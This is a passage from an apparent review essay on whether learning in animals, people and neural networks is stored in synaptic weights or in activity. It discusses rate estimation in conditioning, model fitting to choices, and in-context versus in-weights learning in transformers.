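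Longer silences made learning slower, although each contained more pellets and so should have helped if pairing with food drives learning. Longer tones made learning faster, although the number of pellets per silence stayed the same. Both results follow from ι, and across the experiments the number of pellets needed was about 255/(ι − 1), close to the pigeon formula. The rats kept poking at about the same average rate during tones and poked more during silence, so the tone did not suppress responding either.

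Balsam and colleagues also compared two schedules, one with 20-second tones and silences and one with 80-second tones and silences. Both have an ι of 2, and the rats learned at similar rates. This only partly tests timescale invariance, because pellets arrived on average every 20 seconds of silence in both schedules. In another comparison, they doubled the time between pellets but kept the tones and silences the same length. The rats needed the same number of pellets to learn, much as in studies of partial reinforcement, although twice as many stretches of silence passed without food.

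They measured dopamine in mice performing a related task, in which pressing a lever earned milk except during an 80-second tone. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, dropped when the tone began, stayed lower than during silence, and rose when the tone ended. The difference in level between tone and silence appeared within one or two sessions, but not in mice for which the tone was irrelevant.

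Balsam and colleagues interpret this as a signal of the current reward rate. They say pairing-based models predict that dopamine would ramp up during the tone, and it did not. But the experiment compared one informative schedule with one uninformative one, so it cannot show that dopamine varies in proportion to a rate. Even if the dopamine signal carries rate information, it could also train synapses, as in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory.

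### From rates to synapses

The argument against synapses has two premises: synaptic plasticity is associative, because it depends on neurons being active at nearly the same time, and learning is not, because it depends on rates. The conclusion is that synaptic plasticity cannot be the mechanism of learning. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, gives roughly this argument when describing the position of Balsam, Gallistel and their colleagues. Harris and Gallistel are more cautious, writing that the importance of rates "calls into question" the idea that reward and non-reward adjust something like the conductivity of a synapse.

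In the first premise, "associative" describes how one connection changes, but in the second it describes how an animal's behaviour depends on its training schedule. A system need not behave like its parts. For example, connections that change by a simple local rule can store a duration or belong to a circuit that measures one.

*Adaptive Drift-Diffusion Process to Learn Time Intervals* (2011) describes a model that stores the length of an interval in a learned weight. It learned intervals of 1, 15, 90 and 360 seconds in fewer than 20 trials each. After 100 trials the weight was within 3% of the correct value, and the timing of responses had the same shape at every scale. The model learns when to respond rather than whether a cue is worth responding to, so it does not reproduce the effect of ι, but it shows that a weight can hold a quantity measured in time. Howard (2023) goes further with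 a theoretical proposal in which brain activity represents a timeline of recent events, and connections that change at many different speeds link this timeline to the present event. These connections store how far apart in time events tend to be, and measures of contingency can be calculated from them.

Even the importance of ι may not show that animals estimate rates. *A Passage-of-time Model of the Cerebellar Purkinje Cell* (2016) simulates learning in a single cerebellar cell. A longer wait between the cue and the outcome makes learning noisier, while a longer gap between trials lets the cell replenish a reserve it needs for learning. Together these effects make the number of trials needed to learn about 8,000 times the ratio of wait to gap. With gaps 80 times as long as the waits, the number was roughly constant for waits from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. No part of this cell counts rewards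 or divides one rate by another, but an experimenter who saw only its learning curves might think that it did.

Better evidence against synapses as the only site of memory comes from inside the brain. In an experiment Gershman describes, Johansson and colleagues stimulated the same input fibres in the cerebellum of ferrets every 10 milliseconds, for between 200 and 800 milliseconds, before delivering the signal that drives learning. The input was the same throughout the wait, so strengthening or weakening those synapses could not have marked the right moment. The cells still learned to respond at that moment, which suggests that they stored the interval internally. Gershman also notes that spacing out bursts of stimulation strengthens synapses more, but only up to gaps of about five minutes. The benefit was gone at ten minutes, whereas the mice with five to ten minutes between rewards learned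 more per trial.

### Gershman's two kinds of memory

Gershman accepts much of this case and asks what synaptic plasticity is for, given that it clearly affects learned behaviour. He proposes that synapses and molecules inside cells store different things. Molecules such as RNA, or chemical marks on DNA, store facts about the world, including how long after a tone food usually arrives. These facts make up a generative model, a description of how hidden causes produce what the animal observes. Synapses store a fast, approximate procedure for inferring these causes from observations, which the brain learns because exact Bayesian inference would usually take too much computation.

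In the mathematics, x is what the animal observes, z the hidden cause, θ the facts and φ the synaptic strengths. The shortcut is a probability distribution q(z | x), whose shape depends on φ. Learning reduces a quantity called free energy:

F = E_q[log q(z, θ | x) − log p(x, z, θ)].

Here p is the joint probability under the generative model, and E_q is an average over q. F is lowest when q equals the exact Bayesian posterior. The synapses change by gradient descent on F, and a similar rule adjusts the molecular store.

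Gershman then applies this to conditioning, with x as the cue and z as the time of the next reward. He assumes that a small change in the synapses would alter q by about the same amount for every cue and every reward time. The average synaptic change is then proportional, apart from a constant, to

E[log q(z | x) − log p(z)],

which he identifies with the mutual information between the cue and the reward time. If this is right, a synaptic learning rule can work faster for more informative cues, which is just what critics said it could not do.

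The derivation has serious weaknesses. The probabilities of all possible reward times must add up to one, so a change that was the same for every time would have to be zero. The expression also equals the mutual information only if q is accurate, which it is not at the start of training. Finally, the derivation predicts the wrong relationship between ι and learning speed. Raising ι from 10 to 100 doubles the information, from 3.3 to 6.6 bits, so learning should become about twice as fast, but the pigeon formula makes it eleven times as fast, with 3 rewards needed instead of 33.

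Gershman calls the theory a sketch and much of it speculative. Its most useful part may be the division of labour, which does not depend on the derivation. As support, he cites experiments in which people solved many problems where the evidence was highly diagnostic and the base rates were not. They learned to ignore base rates, then made mistakes when base rates mattered. They seem to have learned a way of making inferences in addition to any particular fact, and he conjectures that synaptic plasticity is responsible for this kind of learning.

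### Rate estimation in a trained network's state

A meta-trained network divides the work similarly, holding the facts about the current task in its state. Error-driven weight changes could build a network whose state estimates rates, which is another reason to doubt the argument from rates to synapses.

Such a state could be as simple as four units' running totals of the time in the chamber, the time with the cue on, the rewards overall and the rewards during the cue. Gates would keep the two cue totals from changing while the cue is off, and fixed connections would calculate ι from all four totals.

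The result of Ortega and colleagues suggests when training would favour this solution. Suppose rewards come at random times, at a constant rate that differs from task to task according to a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities. The best estimate after n rewards in t seconds is

(n + a)/(t + b),

where a and b depend on the range of rates in the training tasks. A fully trained network would therefore have to behave as if it kept counts and durations, the quantities that Gallistel believes animals record.

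Timescale invariance does not follow automatically, because b is a fixed number of seconds. With a = 1 and b = 100, one reward in 10 seconds gives an estimate of 0.018 per second, and one reward in 100 seconds gives 0.010. The wait is ten times as long, but the estimate falls by less than half. If the training rates are spread evenly over a wide logarithmic range, so that rates of 1 to 10 per hour are as common as rates of 10 to 100, the best estimate is close to n/t, and it falls about tenfold when the wait is ten times as long. An engineer would have to choose such a range or build timescale invariance into the network.

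Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, did the latter. Their agent has a recurrent memory with fixed, calculated weights. Each memory unit responds most strongly at a particular delay after an event. These delays are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 time steps, so stretching time shifts the pattern of activity along the row of units without changing its shape. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the rest of the network on tasks such as judging whether an interval was long or short.

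The agent needed about the same number of trials whether the intervals lasted 30 to 48 steps or 300 to 480, whereas LSTM agents learned at different speeds on different timescales. Kabir and colleagues then added a stage that ignores shifts along the row. With this stage, an agent trained on one timescale performed perfectly when everything took two or four times as long, with no further training. So error-driven weight changes can produce nearly timescale-invariant learning, provided the state represents time suitably.

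Kabir and colleagues' agent is not yet a meta-trained rate estimator. They designed its memory by hand, it learned its tasks through weight changes, and they did not vary the ratio of cue time to overall time as conditioning experiments do. No published meta-trained network seems to reproduce the timescale invariance of conditioning. Experiments have shown that reward-driven training can produce a network that learns through changes in its state, and that a suitable memory can make learning speed almost independent of timescale. A single network that does both, and also follows the pigeon formula, is so far possible only in principle.

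The formula might be the hardest part, because animals learn more slowly than the evidence requires. In the example with an ι of 10, Harris and Gallistel's statistical measure of how reliably two rates differ reaches the usual 5% threshold after 3 rewards, whereas the formula gives 33. They suggest that the animal notices the relationship early, but that each trial has only a small chance of producing the response, about 3% in this case. There is no obvious reason why a network trained to maximise reward would wait, unless most cues in its training tasks had been useless.

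Applying the idea to rats raises two further problems. The rats were eight to ten weeks old and had never been in an experiment, so any meta-training must have come from ordinary life or from evolution. They also had one session a day for 42 days. A frozen network can carry its totals from one session to the next unless the programmer resets them, but Gershman points out that noise quickly degrades information held in ongoing brain activity. The rats therefore probably stored what they learned between sessions in a more durable form, whether in synapses or in molecules. This makes the state of a meta-trained network a more plausible model of learning within a session than of overnight memory.

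Even if rats had followed a delta rule perfectly, this would not have shown that their synapses were changing, since a leaky unit with fixed weights follows the same rule. Blocking, which textbooks often present as a sign of error correction, is not conclusive either, because Rate Estimation Theory explains it by subtraction. If food comes once every 10 seconds during a tone, and at the same rate when a light is added, subtracting the tone's rate leaves zero for the light. An animal could store the totals for this subtraction in neural activity, synapses or molecules, and it would ignore the light in each case.

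## Inferring the learning process from models fitted to choices

The conditioning experiments compared how many rewards or trials different groups of animals needed before they responded. Researchers who study choices can use finer evidence, because every choice follows a particular history of choices and rewards. They write several possible learning rules as equations and find which one makes the recorded choices most probable.

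### Fitting and comparing models

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) illustrates the method with a two-armed bandit whose arms pay out on 20% and 80% of pulls. It considers five models of the player. The simplest chooses at random, possibly with a preference for one side. Another usually repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. A delta-rule model estimates what each arm pays. A "choice kernel" model does not use rewards and tends to repeat the player's recent choices. The last combines the delta rule with the choice kernel.

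The delta rule needs a second equation to turn its estimates into choices. The usual one is the softmax, which for two arms gives

P(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_left − V_right))).

When β is 0, the player chooses at random, and when β is large, the player nearly always picks the arm with the higher estimate. Suppose both estimates start at 0.5, β is 5, and the player wins on the left and then chooses left again. With a learning rate of 0.2, the left estimate rises to 0.6 and the model gives the second choice a probability of 0.62. With a rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.75 and the probability is 0.78, so this choice is slight evidence for the higher rate. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of all the choices, and a computer searches for the learning rate and β that maximise it.

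A model with more parameters will almost always fit the same data better, even if the extra parameters capture only noise. Researchers therefore test models on choices they left out of the fitting, or penalise each parameter. Under one common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, an extra parameter is worth including for a record of 1,000 choices only if it makes the whole record at least about 32 times as likely.

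The next step is to test the procedure on choices generated by a known model. Wilson and Collins simulated players who followed each of the five models, then fitted all five to every player. When the players' choices were fairly noisy, the comparison selected the random model for every player who followed it, but selected the combined model for only 30% of the players who followed that one. Yet a player for whom the combined model was selected had a 97% probability of having followed it, compared with only 54% for the random model, because many noisy players of other kinds also look random. These probabilities assume that the five models were equally likely beforehand and that one of them is true. The second assumption is doubtful for a real person, since the comparison ranks only the models that someone thought to include.

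Even the best-fitting model may be unable to produce the behaviour. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated reinforcement learner playing a bandit whose better arm changes. The choice kernel predicts this learner's choices better than the win-stay, lose-shift rule does, because the learner often repeats itself. But the choice kernel ignores reward, so it cannot follow the change when it plays alone. It predicted well because at every step it was given the learner's past choices, which already reflected reward.

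Researchers can catch this kind of failure by simulating the task with choices generated by the fitted model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) applied this check to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In a task where the better of two arms changed after 50 trials, Centaur's own choices shifted only weakly towards the new better arm on average, and in some runs did not shift at all.

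### From a fitted equation to a mechanism

Suppose the delta rule outperforms the other models in the comparison, is recovered reliably from simulated data and reproduces the behaviour. We then have good reason to think that choices depend on past outcomes roughly as the rule describes. To conclude that synapses store the estimate, we need a further premise, such as that nothing else in this agent could store it. We cannot establish that premise from the choices, because a leaky unit with fixed connections follows the same equation.

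A learning rate can be fitted to a language model's choices even when its weights do not change. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) fitted eight models of the kind used for people to language models' choices in bandit tasks. Models with separate learning rates for outcomes that confirm or contradict expectations, or with separate noise settings for training and test, came out best more often than simpler ones. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) likewise fitted a delta rule with a softmax. The language models were learning in context, so the fitted "learning rate" describes how their response to the context changes with each new outcome. Many readers would take the same number, fitted to a rat's choices, for a property of its synapses.

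A fitted learning rate is not a stable property of a person. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate after positive outcomes was 0.22 when people matched butterflies to flowers with unreliable feedback, 0.77 when a gold coin kept switching between two boxes, and 0.07 when they learned which key went with each of several pictures. Some of this variation is expected, since the coin moved and the correct flowers and keys did not. But Eckstein and colleagues found no evidence that learning rates generalised between tasks, and some changed with age in opposite directions. A fitted rate also depends partly on what else is in the model. The model for the picture task included a separate working memory, which could account for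 much of the fast learning and leave a low rate for the rest.

### Working memory and habit in human learning

The design of the picture task helps to separate the two processes. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) used the task to examine how much of people's learning from reward follows a delta rule. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia.

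In six of the datasets, each block introduces a new set of pictures, and one of three keys is always correct for each picture. The pictures appear in mixed order, 10 to 15 times each, and the participant learns after every press whether it was right. The number of pictures in a block, called the set size, varies from two to six. People are close to perfect almost at once with two pictures but improve gradually with six.

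Earlier work explained this pattern with two processes running side by side. Working memory stores the latest outcome immediately, but it holds only a few items and soon forgets them. A delta rule learns slowly, with no limit on the number of pictures. The probability of pressing each key is a weighted average of the two:

π = w π_WM + (1 − w) π_slow, where w = ρ min(1, K/n).

Here n is the set size, K is the capacity of working memory, and ρ is the person's overall reliance on working memory. If K is 3, the weight of working memory halves when the set grows from three pictures to six, and the slow process becomes easier to see.

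Collins tested the slow process by looking at mistakes. Suppose keys 1 and 3 are both wrong for a picture of a triangle, and a participant has pressed key 1 twice and never pressed key 3. Under a delta rule, those two failures lower the value of key 1, so the next mistake is more likely to be key 3. With starting values of one third, a learning rate of 0.1 and the β of 25 that Collins used, key 3 is about five times as likely as key 1. When people make a mistake, they should therefore tend to press the wrong key they have tried less often for that picture.

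At small set sizes, people tended to avoid the mistakes they had already made most often. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that set size. In two datasets, it reversed late in learning at large set sizes, and people tended to repeat their most frequent mistakes. Random pressing can't explain the disappearance, because enough of it to hide the tendency would have made people far less accurate than they were.

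The delta rule could not explain it either, even in a version that learned nothing from failures. Working memory still has some influence at six pictures and steers people away from recent mistakes, so the slow process has to push in the other direction. The best model in all six datasets had a slow process that treats every press as a success:

H becomes H + a(1 − H).

The process that Collins calls habit-like strengthens the link between a picture and a key whenever the participant presses that key, whether or not it was correct. In the triangle example, with the same settings, this process alone would make the participant about 24 times as likely to repeat key 1 as to try key 3. The process is associative, but it has no reward prediction error and does not estimate value.

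The seventh dataset provided a test of whether reliable feedback had made averaging over rewards unnecessary. In this version of the task, 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials, depending on the block. The best-fitting model again combined a fast process that used outcomes with a slow one that ignored them.

When Collins simulated a habit that ignores reward in an ordinary two-armed bandit, it performed at chance on its own. Combined with a simple memory for the last outcome on each arm, it came to favour the better arm much as a delta rule would. The memory picks the better arm more often, and the habit then strengthens whatever the memory picks. Someone who fitted models to a standard bandit could easily mistake this pair for a delta-rule learner. The test on mistakes can't be used there, because a player with two arms has only one wrong choice.

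Collins does not rule out reward learning altogether. A model with all three processes reproduced the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted worse than the best-fitting model, and other forms of reinforcement learning might also reproduce that pattern.

Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, give a reason not to rule out reward learning. They fitted both choices and response times from a similar task. The two processes are hard to separate from choices alone because they often favour the same key, but slowly growing values should also make responses gradually faster. Including response times gave a much lower learning rate for the slow process than fitting choices alone, 0.0073 in the healthy group. When they simulated data with known learning rates, fits to choices alone overestimated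 those rates.

They then used the fitted values to predict a later test, in which participants saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and chose the one that had earned more reward. The choice-only model overestimated accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and the model with response times underestimated it by about 2. This supports a slow process that tracks reward, but not conclusively, because both models contained a delta rule and the test did not compare that rule with a habit. The pictures that earned the most were also those for which people had settled on one key, so a habit might have predicted some of the same choices.

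### The capacity premise in people and in networks

Set size, the number of pictures, can help distinguish working memory from reinforcement learning only if it affects one and not the other. Bera and colleagues explicitly assume that working memory is sensitive to set size and delay, and that incremental reinforcement learning is not. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* relies on the same assumption. Its participants learned faster when there were fewer pictures, and it cites earlier modelling and brain recordings to attribute this to greater use of working memory rather than faster reinforcement learning.

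For people, the premise has independent support, because research on short-term memory shows that we can actively hold only a few things in mind. Collins restricted K to between 2 and 5 partly for this reason. Collins also found that replacing the capacity-limited memory with a process that merely forgets made the fit significantly worse.

The premise is about human working memory, though, and does not apply to neural activity in general. For each picture in the picture task, a network must store whether no key has been ruled out, which one of the three has been ruled out, or which one is right. That makes seven possibilities per picture and 117,649 for six pictures, which 17 binary units can store. An LSTM with 48 units should have ample room, and a transformer could keep the whole block in its context.

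Such a network, meta-trained on blocks of this kind and then frozen, could learn each picture in a set of six in as few attempts as each picture in a set of two. All of this learning would happen in the network's state, so an observer who took the missing set-size effect as a sign of learning in the weights would be wrong.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because learning can slow as the set grows even when everything the network learns is in its weights. If a network learns by gradient descent and uses the same connections for different pictures, each update for one picture can disturb what it has learned about the others. A frozen network that had met only two or three pictures at a time in meta-training might also fail at six because it had not practised with sets that large, even if its state had room for them. To interpret a set-size effect in an artificial network, we need to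 know the size of its state, how it represents the pictures and what it trained on.

Even in people, separating a fast process from a slow one does not show where either is stored. Collins suggests that the habit might reflect connections within the cortex that strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together, but bases this on neuroscience rather than on the fits to choices.

### Letting the data determine the update rule

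Collins and Bera both compared models written by hand. Another approach is to fit a very flexible model to the choices and see what rule it learns. Ji-An and colleagues, whose analysis of meta-trained agents on the two-step task appeared earlier, used this approach mainly on living subjects. They trained small recurrent networks to predict the next choice of an individual monkey, rat, mouse or person, using eight datasets from six tasks.

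A two-unit network has two numbers that change from trial to trial, while its weights stay fixed after fitting. A delta-rule model with two values and a fixed learning rate also has two changing numbers. Ji-An and colleagues therefore compared networks with classical models that had the same number of changing variables, and the networks predicted choices better. Networks of one to four units were enough to predict the animals' choices. Networks of 5 to 20 units best predicted people's choices, though those with two to four units still beat classical models with the same number of changing variables.

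The networks were more flexible than the classical models. A network with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a classical model had 2 to 10 parameters. To guard against overfitting, Ji-An and colleagues scored every model on trials left out of the fitting. They also fitted networks to simulated delta-rule and Bayesian players. The best network predicted these players' choices as well as the model that generated them, and had as many units as that model had variables. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one subject to outperform the classical models, unless it was trained with guidance from a larger network fitted to all the subjects.

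Because the networks are small, a researcher can plot how each outcome changes their state. In one task, two monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. In a network fitted to one monkey, the value of an unrewarded choice moved towards the value of the other option. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.3, the other has 0.8, and the update rate is 0.2. A failure then raises the chosen value to 0.4, whereas a delta rule would lower it to 0.24. When Ji-An and colleagues added this update to a classical model, the model predicted choices nearly as well as the two-unit network.

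From this we can infer, in the notation of the general argument, roughly how many numbers z must contain to predict these choices and how U changes them after each outcome, but not where they are stored. The fitted network's weights are fixed because they describe the monkey's learning rule, and they would be fixed even if that rule were a form of synaptic plasticity. The changing activity of the network's two units could equally correspond to changing synapses in the monkey or to a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons.

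Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, searched for learning rules in the form of short computer programs. Their system, DataDIVER, uses a language model to edit programs repeatedly. It first keeps the programs that best predict the choices, then simplifies them while keeping prediction quality above a set level. Across five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the best-predicting programs did about as well as recurrent networks overall.

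In the human task, people chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The programs seemed at first to update the chosen option with an ordinary delta rule. Kasenberg and colleagues then automatically removed or simplified one operation at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. They found that they could reduce the update to overwriting the old value with the latest reward. This is a delta rule with a learning rate of 1, since V + 1 × (r − V) = r. If an option valued at 60 pays 40 points, its new value is 40, whereas a rate of 0.2 would give 56. The values of the unchosen options changed gradually, moving towards an average of recent rewards.

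Together, these updates imply a pattern that an ordinary delta rule does not. A high reward on the last trial should encourage a person to repeat the choice, but high rewards from earlier trials should encourage switching. This is because the latest reward erases the effect of earlier rewards on the chosen option's value, while those earlier rewards still raise the values of the alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the human choices, where rewards from 2 to 10 trials back made people less likely to repeat. This supports the discovered program beyond its good fit, although they still describe such programs as candidate hypotheses that may not match what the brain does.

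Kasenberg and colleagues point out that overwriting resembles the fast working memory in Collins's model. But a single large change to a connection strength would overwrite a value just as well.

Even the direction in which a value moves can depend on the model. In another four-option task, Ji-An and colleagues found that rewards sometimes lowered the values of unchosen options, whereas the programs raise them. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because softmax choice probabilities depend only on the differences between values. Adding ten points to all four options would leave every probability unchanged. A model that raises the chosen option by ten therefore predicts the same choices as one that lowers the other three by ten, so choice data cannot distinguish them.

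## Inferring the learning process from training order and unfamiliar tasks

Besides fitting models to a learner's choices, an experimenter can change what the learner encounters, for instance by presenting the same examples in a different order or by setting a task unlike any in training. Researchers use both tests on networks that can learn in their weights and in their state. Like set-size tests in people, these tests depend on assumptions about how each kind of learning behaves.

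### Blocked and interleaved examples

When a simple rule separates two categories, people learn better from blocked examples, in which all of one category comes before the other. When no simple rule does, they learn better from interleaved examples, which mix the categories. Psychologists often explain this with two learning systems, one that tests rules and one that learns gradually. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, asked whether one network could produce both effects.

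The items resemble lines that vary in length and orientation. Each feature has eight possible values, which makes 64 items. In the rule-like task, one feature determines the category. For example, short lines might be A and long lines B. In the rotated task, the boundary runs diagonally across the grid of lengths and orientations, so neither feature alone determines the category. The network learns from 16 items in each category and is tested on the other 32.

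Russin and colleagues first trained transformers with random starting weights directly on these tasks. Such a network has not learned to use examples in its context, so it can learn only through its weights. They then meta-trained other transformers on 12,000 rule-like tasks, all with blocked examples, and froze their weights. Finally, they let those weights change again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

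| Network | Items scored | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, interleaved | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only in weights | Studied | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 97.9 |
| Meta-trained, weights frozen | New | 99.1 | 88.9 | 70.9 | 62.8 |
| Meta-trained, weights changing | Studied | – | – | 61.8 | 100.0 |

The 50% scores come from catastrophic forgetting. While the network trains on B, the updates overwrite what the same weights had stored about A, so the network gets only the most recent category right. Interleaving prevents this because every few updates include examples of both categories.

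The frozen network shows the opposite effect on the rule-like task, where blocking helps. A meta-trained network whose weights can also change therefore reproduces the human pattern, with a blocking advantage on the rule-like task and an interleaving advantage on the rotated one. However, the two halves of the pattern come from different measures, because Russin and colleagues mainly compare accuracy on new items before further training with accuracy on studied items after it. The network's interleaving advantage, at 38 percentage points, is also larger than the modest human one.

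### Why success in the state leaves the weights alone

The balance between learning in the state and learning in the weights follows from how errors drive weight changes, without a separate mechanism to select between them. With log loss, the error signal at the output for the correct answer is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave that answer. If the context lets the network answer with a probability of 0.99, the signal is 0.01. If the context helps little and p is 0.6, the signal is 0.4, which is forty times as large. On the rule-like task, learning in the state succeeds, so the weights remain almost unchanged. On the rotated task, it often fails, so the weights change a good deal and blocked training causes forgetting.

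In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), the published version of the study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank showed that this also affects memory. They randomly blocked the network's attention to examples in its context to simulate an overloaded working memory. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but later remembered the studied examples better when tested without any context. Experiments with people have similarly found worse retention after easy learning than after learning under a heavier memory load. Quick, accurate learning by the network would therefore indicate a weaker change in its weights, although an observer might infer the opposite from its behaviour.

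A second task shows that order can matter in two separate places. Each of 25 coloured animals has a position on a five-by-five grid, where its colour gives one coordinate and the type of animal gives the other. The learner studies nine combinations, one full row and one full column, and must work out the positions of the other 16. In the original human experiment, 47 of 58 people generalised to the new combinations after blocked study, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved study. The frozen meta-trained network answered 100% of the test questions correctly when the examples were blocked and 23.3% when they were interleaved. Networks that learned only in their weights could learn the nine studied combinations but failed on the new ones in either order.

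During further training, each input to the meta-trained network contains all nine study examples followed by a question about one of them, so the experimenter can order the examples within the context separately from the questions across weight updates. When Russin and colleagues varied the two orders independently, generalisation on the rule-like task depended on the order within the context. Forgetting occurred when errors were large and the questions came in blocks. In a person, one stream of experience presumably feeds both working memory and synaptic change, so an experimenter cannot vary the two orders separately.

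### Where the blocking advantage comes from

The networks had practised only on blocked, rule-like tasks and later did best on them, so a blocking advantage cannot be taken as the signature of learning in activations. Russin and colleagues also meta-trained networks on rotated grids instead. With their weights frozen, these networks did well on rotated tasks and showed a blocking advantage there, while further training caused forgetting on the supposedly simple rule-like tasks. A rule was easy for a network if the network's training had made the relevant features familiar.

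The examples in a context carry the same information about the categories whether they are blocked or shuffled. An ideal learner who knew that order was arbitrary would reach the same conclusion from both, as the Bayesian counter does with wins and losses. Training a network only on blocked contexts puts no pressure on it to handle shuffled ones, and the optimality argument of Ortega and colleagues does not cover how it will respond to them.

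Language models are a less contrived case, since nobody arranged their training data to favour blocked examples. Russin and colleagues gave the grid task in words to two models that are now several generations old. On the rule-like version, Llama 2 answered 93.9% of questions correctly after blocked examples and 83.0% after interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%, but it was tested on only 80 questions per condition, and the difference was not statistically significant by itself. On rotated grids, Llama 2 fell to about 24% in both orders and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. Russin and colleagues speculate that the models favour blocking because people tend to write about related things together, which would mean the effect still comes from the training data.

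Learning in the state can also suffer from interference. *When Context Sticks* (2026) tested transformers on contexts that began with examples of a linear function and then switched to a quadratic one. Error on the quadratic function rose with the number of linear examples and fell as more quadratic examples followed. The size of the effect depended on the training curriculum, and networks trained in random order were especially vulnerable to misleading early examples.

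In that experiment, old evidence disrupts new learning, which is the reverse of catastrophic forgetting, where new learning erases the old. But a frozen network can also lose old learning in this way. Suppose one leaky unit with a rate of 0.2 estimates how often the answer is B. It starts at 0.5 and receives 16 As, entered as 0, followed by 16 Bs, entered as 1. It finishes at 0.97, with almost no trace of the As. If the As and Bs alternate, it stays near 0.5. So a network whose weights never change could show an interleaving advantage. A learner that does change its weights may forget little if it stores different items in separate sets of connections. Russin and colleagues note that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, is thought to reduce forgetting in roughly this way.

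### Recalling a stored task or working out a new one

The other test is meant to show whether a frozen network has learned a new task or only recognised one from training. Coins make the difference easy to see. Imagine one network trained only on coins that land heads 80% or 20% of the time, and another trained on coins of every possible bias. If both have learned optimally, they predict the next head with these probabilities:

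| Tosses so far | Trained on two coins | Trained on all biases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

After a hundred tosses of an 80% coin, the two networks are almost impossible to tell apart, although the first needs fewer tosses to reach the right answer on familiar coins. A novel-task test can distinguish them by using a 60% coin, because the first network can only decide which of its two familiar coins it is dealing with. Not every new coin would distinguish them, since both networks would predict 0.5 if a coin gave 50 heads in 100 tosses. A tester therefore has to know the training tasks to choose a useful new one.

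The test tells us how much of the solution the weights already contained, not where the network stores the tosses it has just observed.

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) reports a test of this kind on 530 people and on transformers. In the human version, seven pictures and seven numbers alternate around a ring, with a copy of one picture in the centre. The correct number is always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody tells the participants this, but they get feedback after each answer. They can either discover the rule or memorise which number goes with each picture.

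In the first experiment, four groups of 30 people practised with different mixtures of pictures. In the varied group, each picture appeared in the centre equally often. In the most repetitive group, a single picture accounted for about 92% of trials. Accuracy at the end of practice averaged 85.6% and did not depend on the mixture. When tested on entirely new pictures, where only the rule could help, the varied group scored 85.7% and the most repetitive group 17.0%. When the central picture was familiar and all the pictures around it were new, so that only memory could help, the varied group scored 7.3% and the most repetitive group 97.4%. Guessing would give 10%. Transformers showed a similar pattern.

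A third test put the rule and the memory in conflict by placing a familiar picture in the ring with a different number from the one it had in practice. Some learners acquire both strategies. When half the trials came from a varied mixture and half from a repetitive one, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both other tests. Only the conflict test shows which strategy these learners use when both are available.

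Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield call using the ring "in-context learning" and recalling pairs "in-weights learning". For the transformers, these terms describe where the information for an answer comes from, though the "three steps clockwise" rule also has to be in the weights. For people, the terms are an analogy. Someone who remembers the rule from one trial to the next must store it somewhere, and the test does not show whether that is in synapses.

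People and transformers also responded differently to training order in this task. People who practised with varied pictures first and repetitive ones later did better on new pictures than those who had the reverse order, and equally well on recall. Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. Two learners that respond similarly to the mixture of examples can therefore respond differently to their order, so similar behaviour on one test does not reliably predict similar behaviour on another.

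### Predicting the shift without looking at the weights

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used behaviour to follow this difference through training. They trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns, solve regression problems and label items, in each case using only a fixed number of tasks drawn from a wide distribution. They compared the transformers' outputs with those of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the training tasks, while the generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution.

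The transformers ended up matching the memorising predictor when trained on few tasks and the generalising one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalised at first, then shifted towards memorising as training continued. Testing the same network on novel tasks could therefore give different results at points a few thousand training steps apart.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but it requires a stored list of them. They assume that networks begin with a preference for simple solutions, which evidence from training gradually outweighs. In their model, the log odds in favour of memorising are

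η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is than the other predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing their code and data with standard software. α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the transformer's outputs. The first term grows with training, and the second grows with the number of tasks because the list gets longer.

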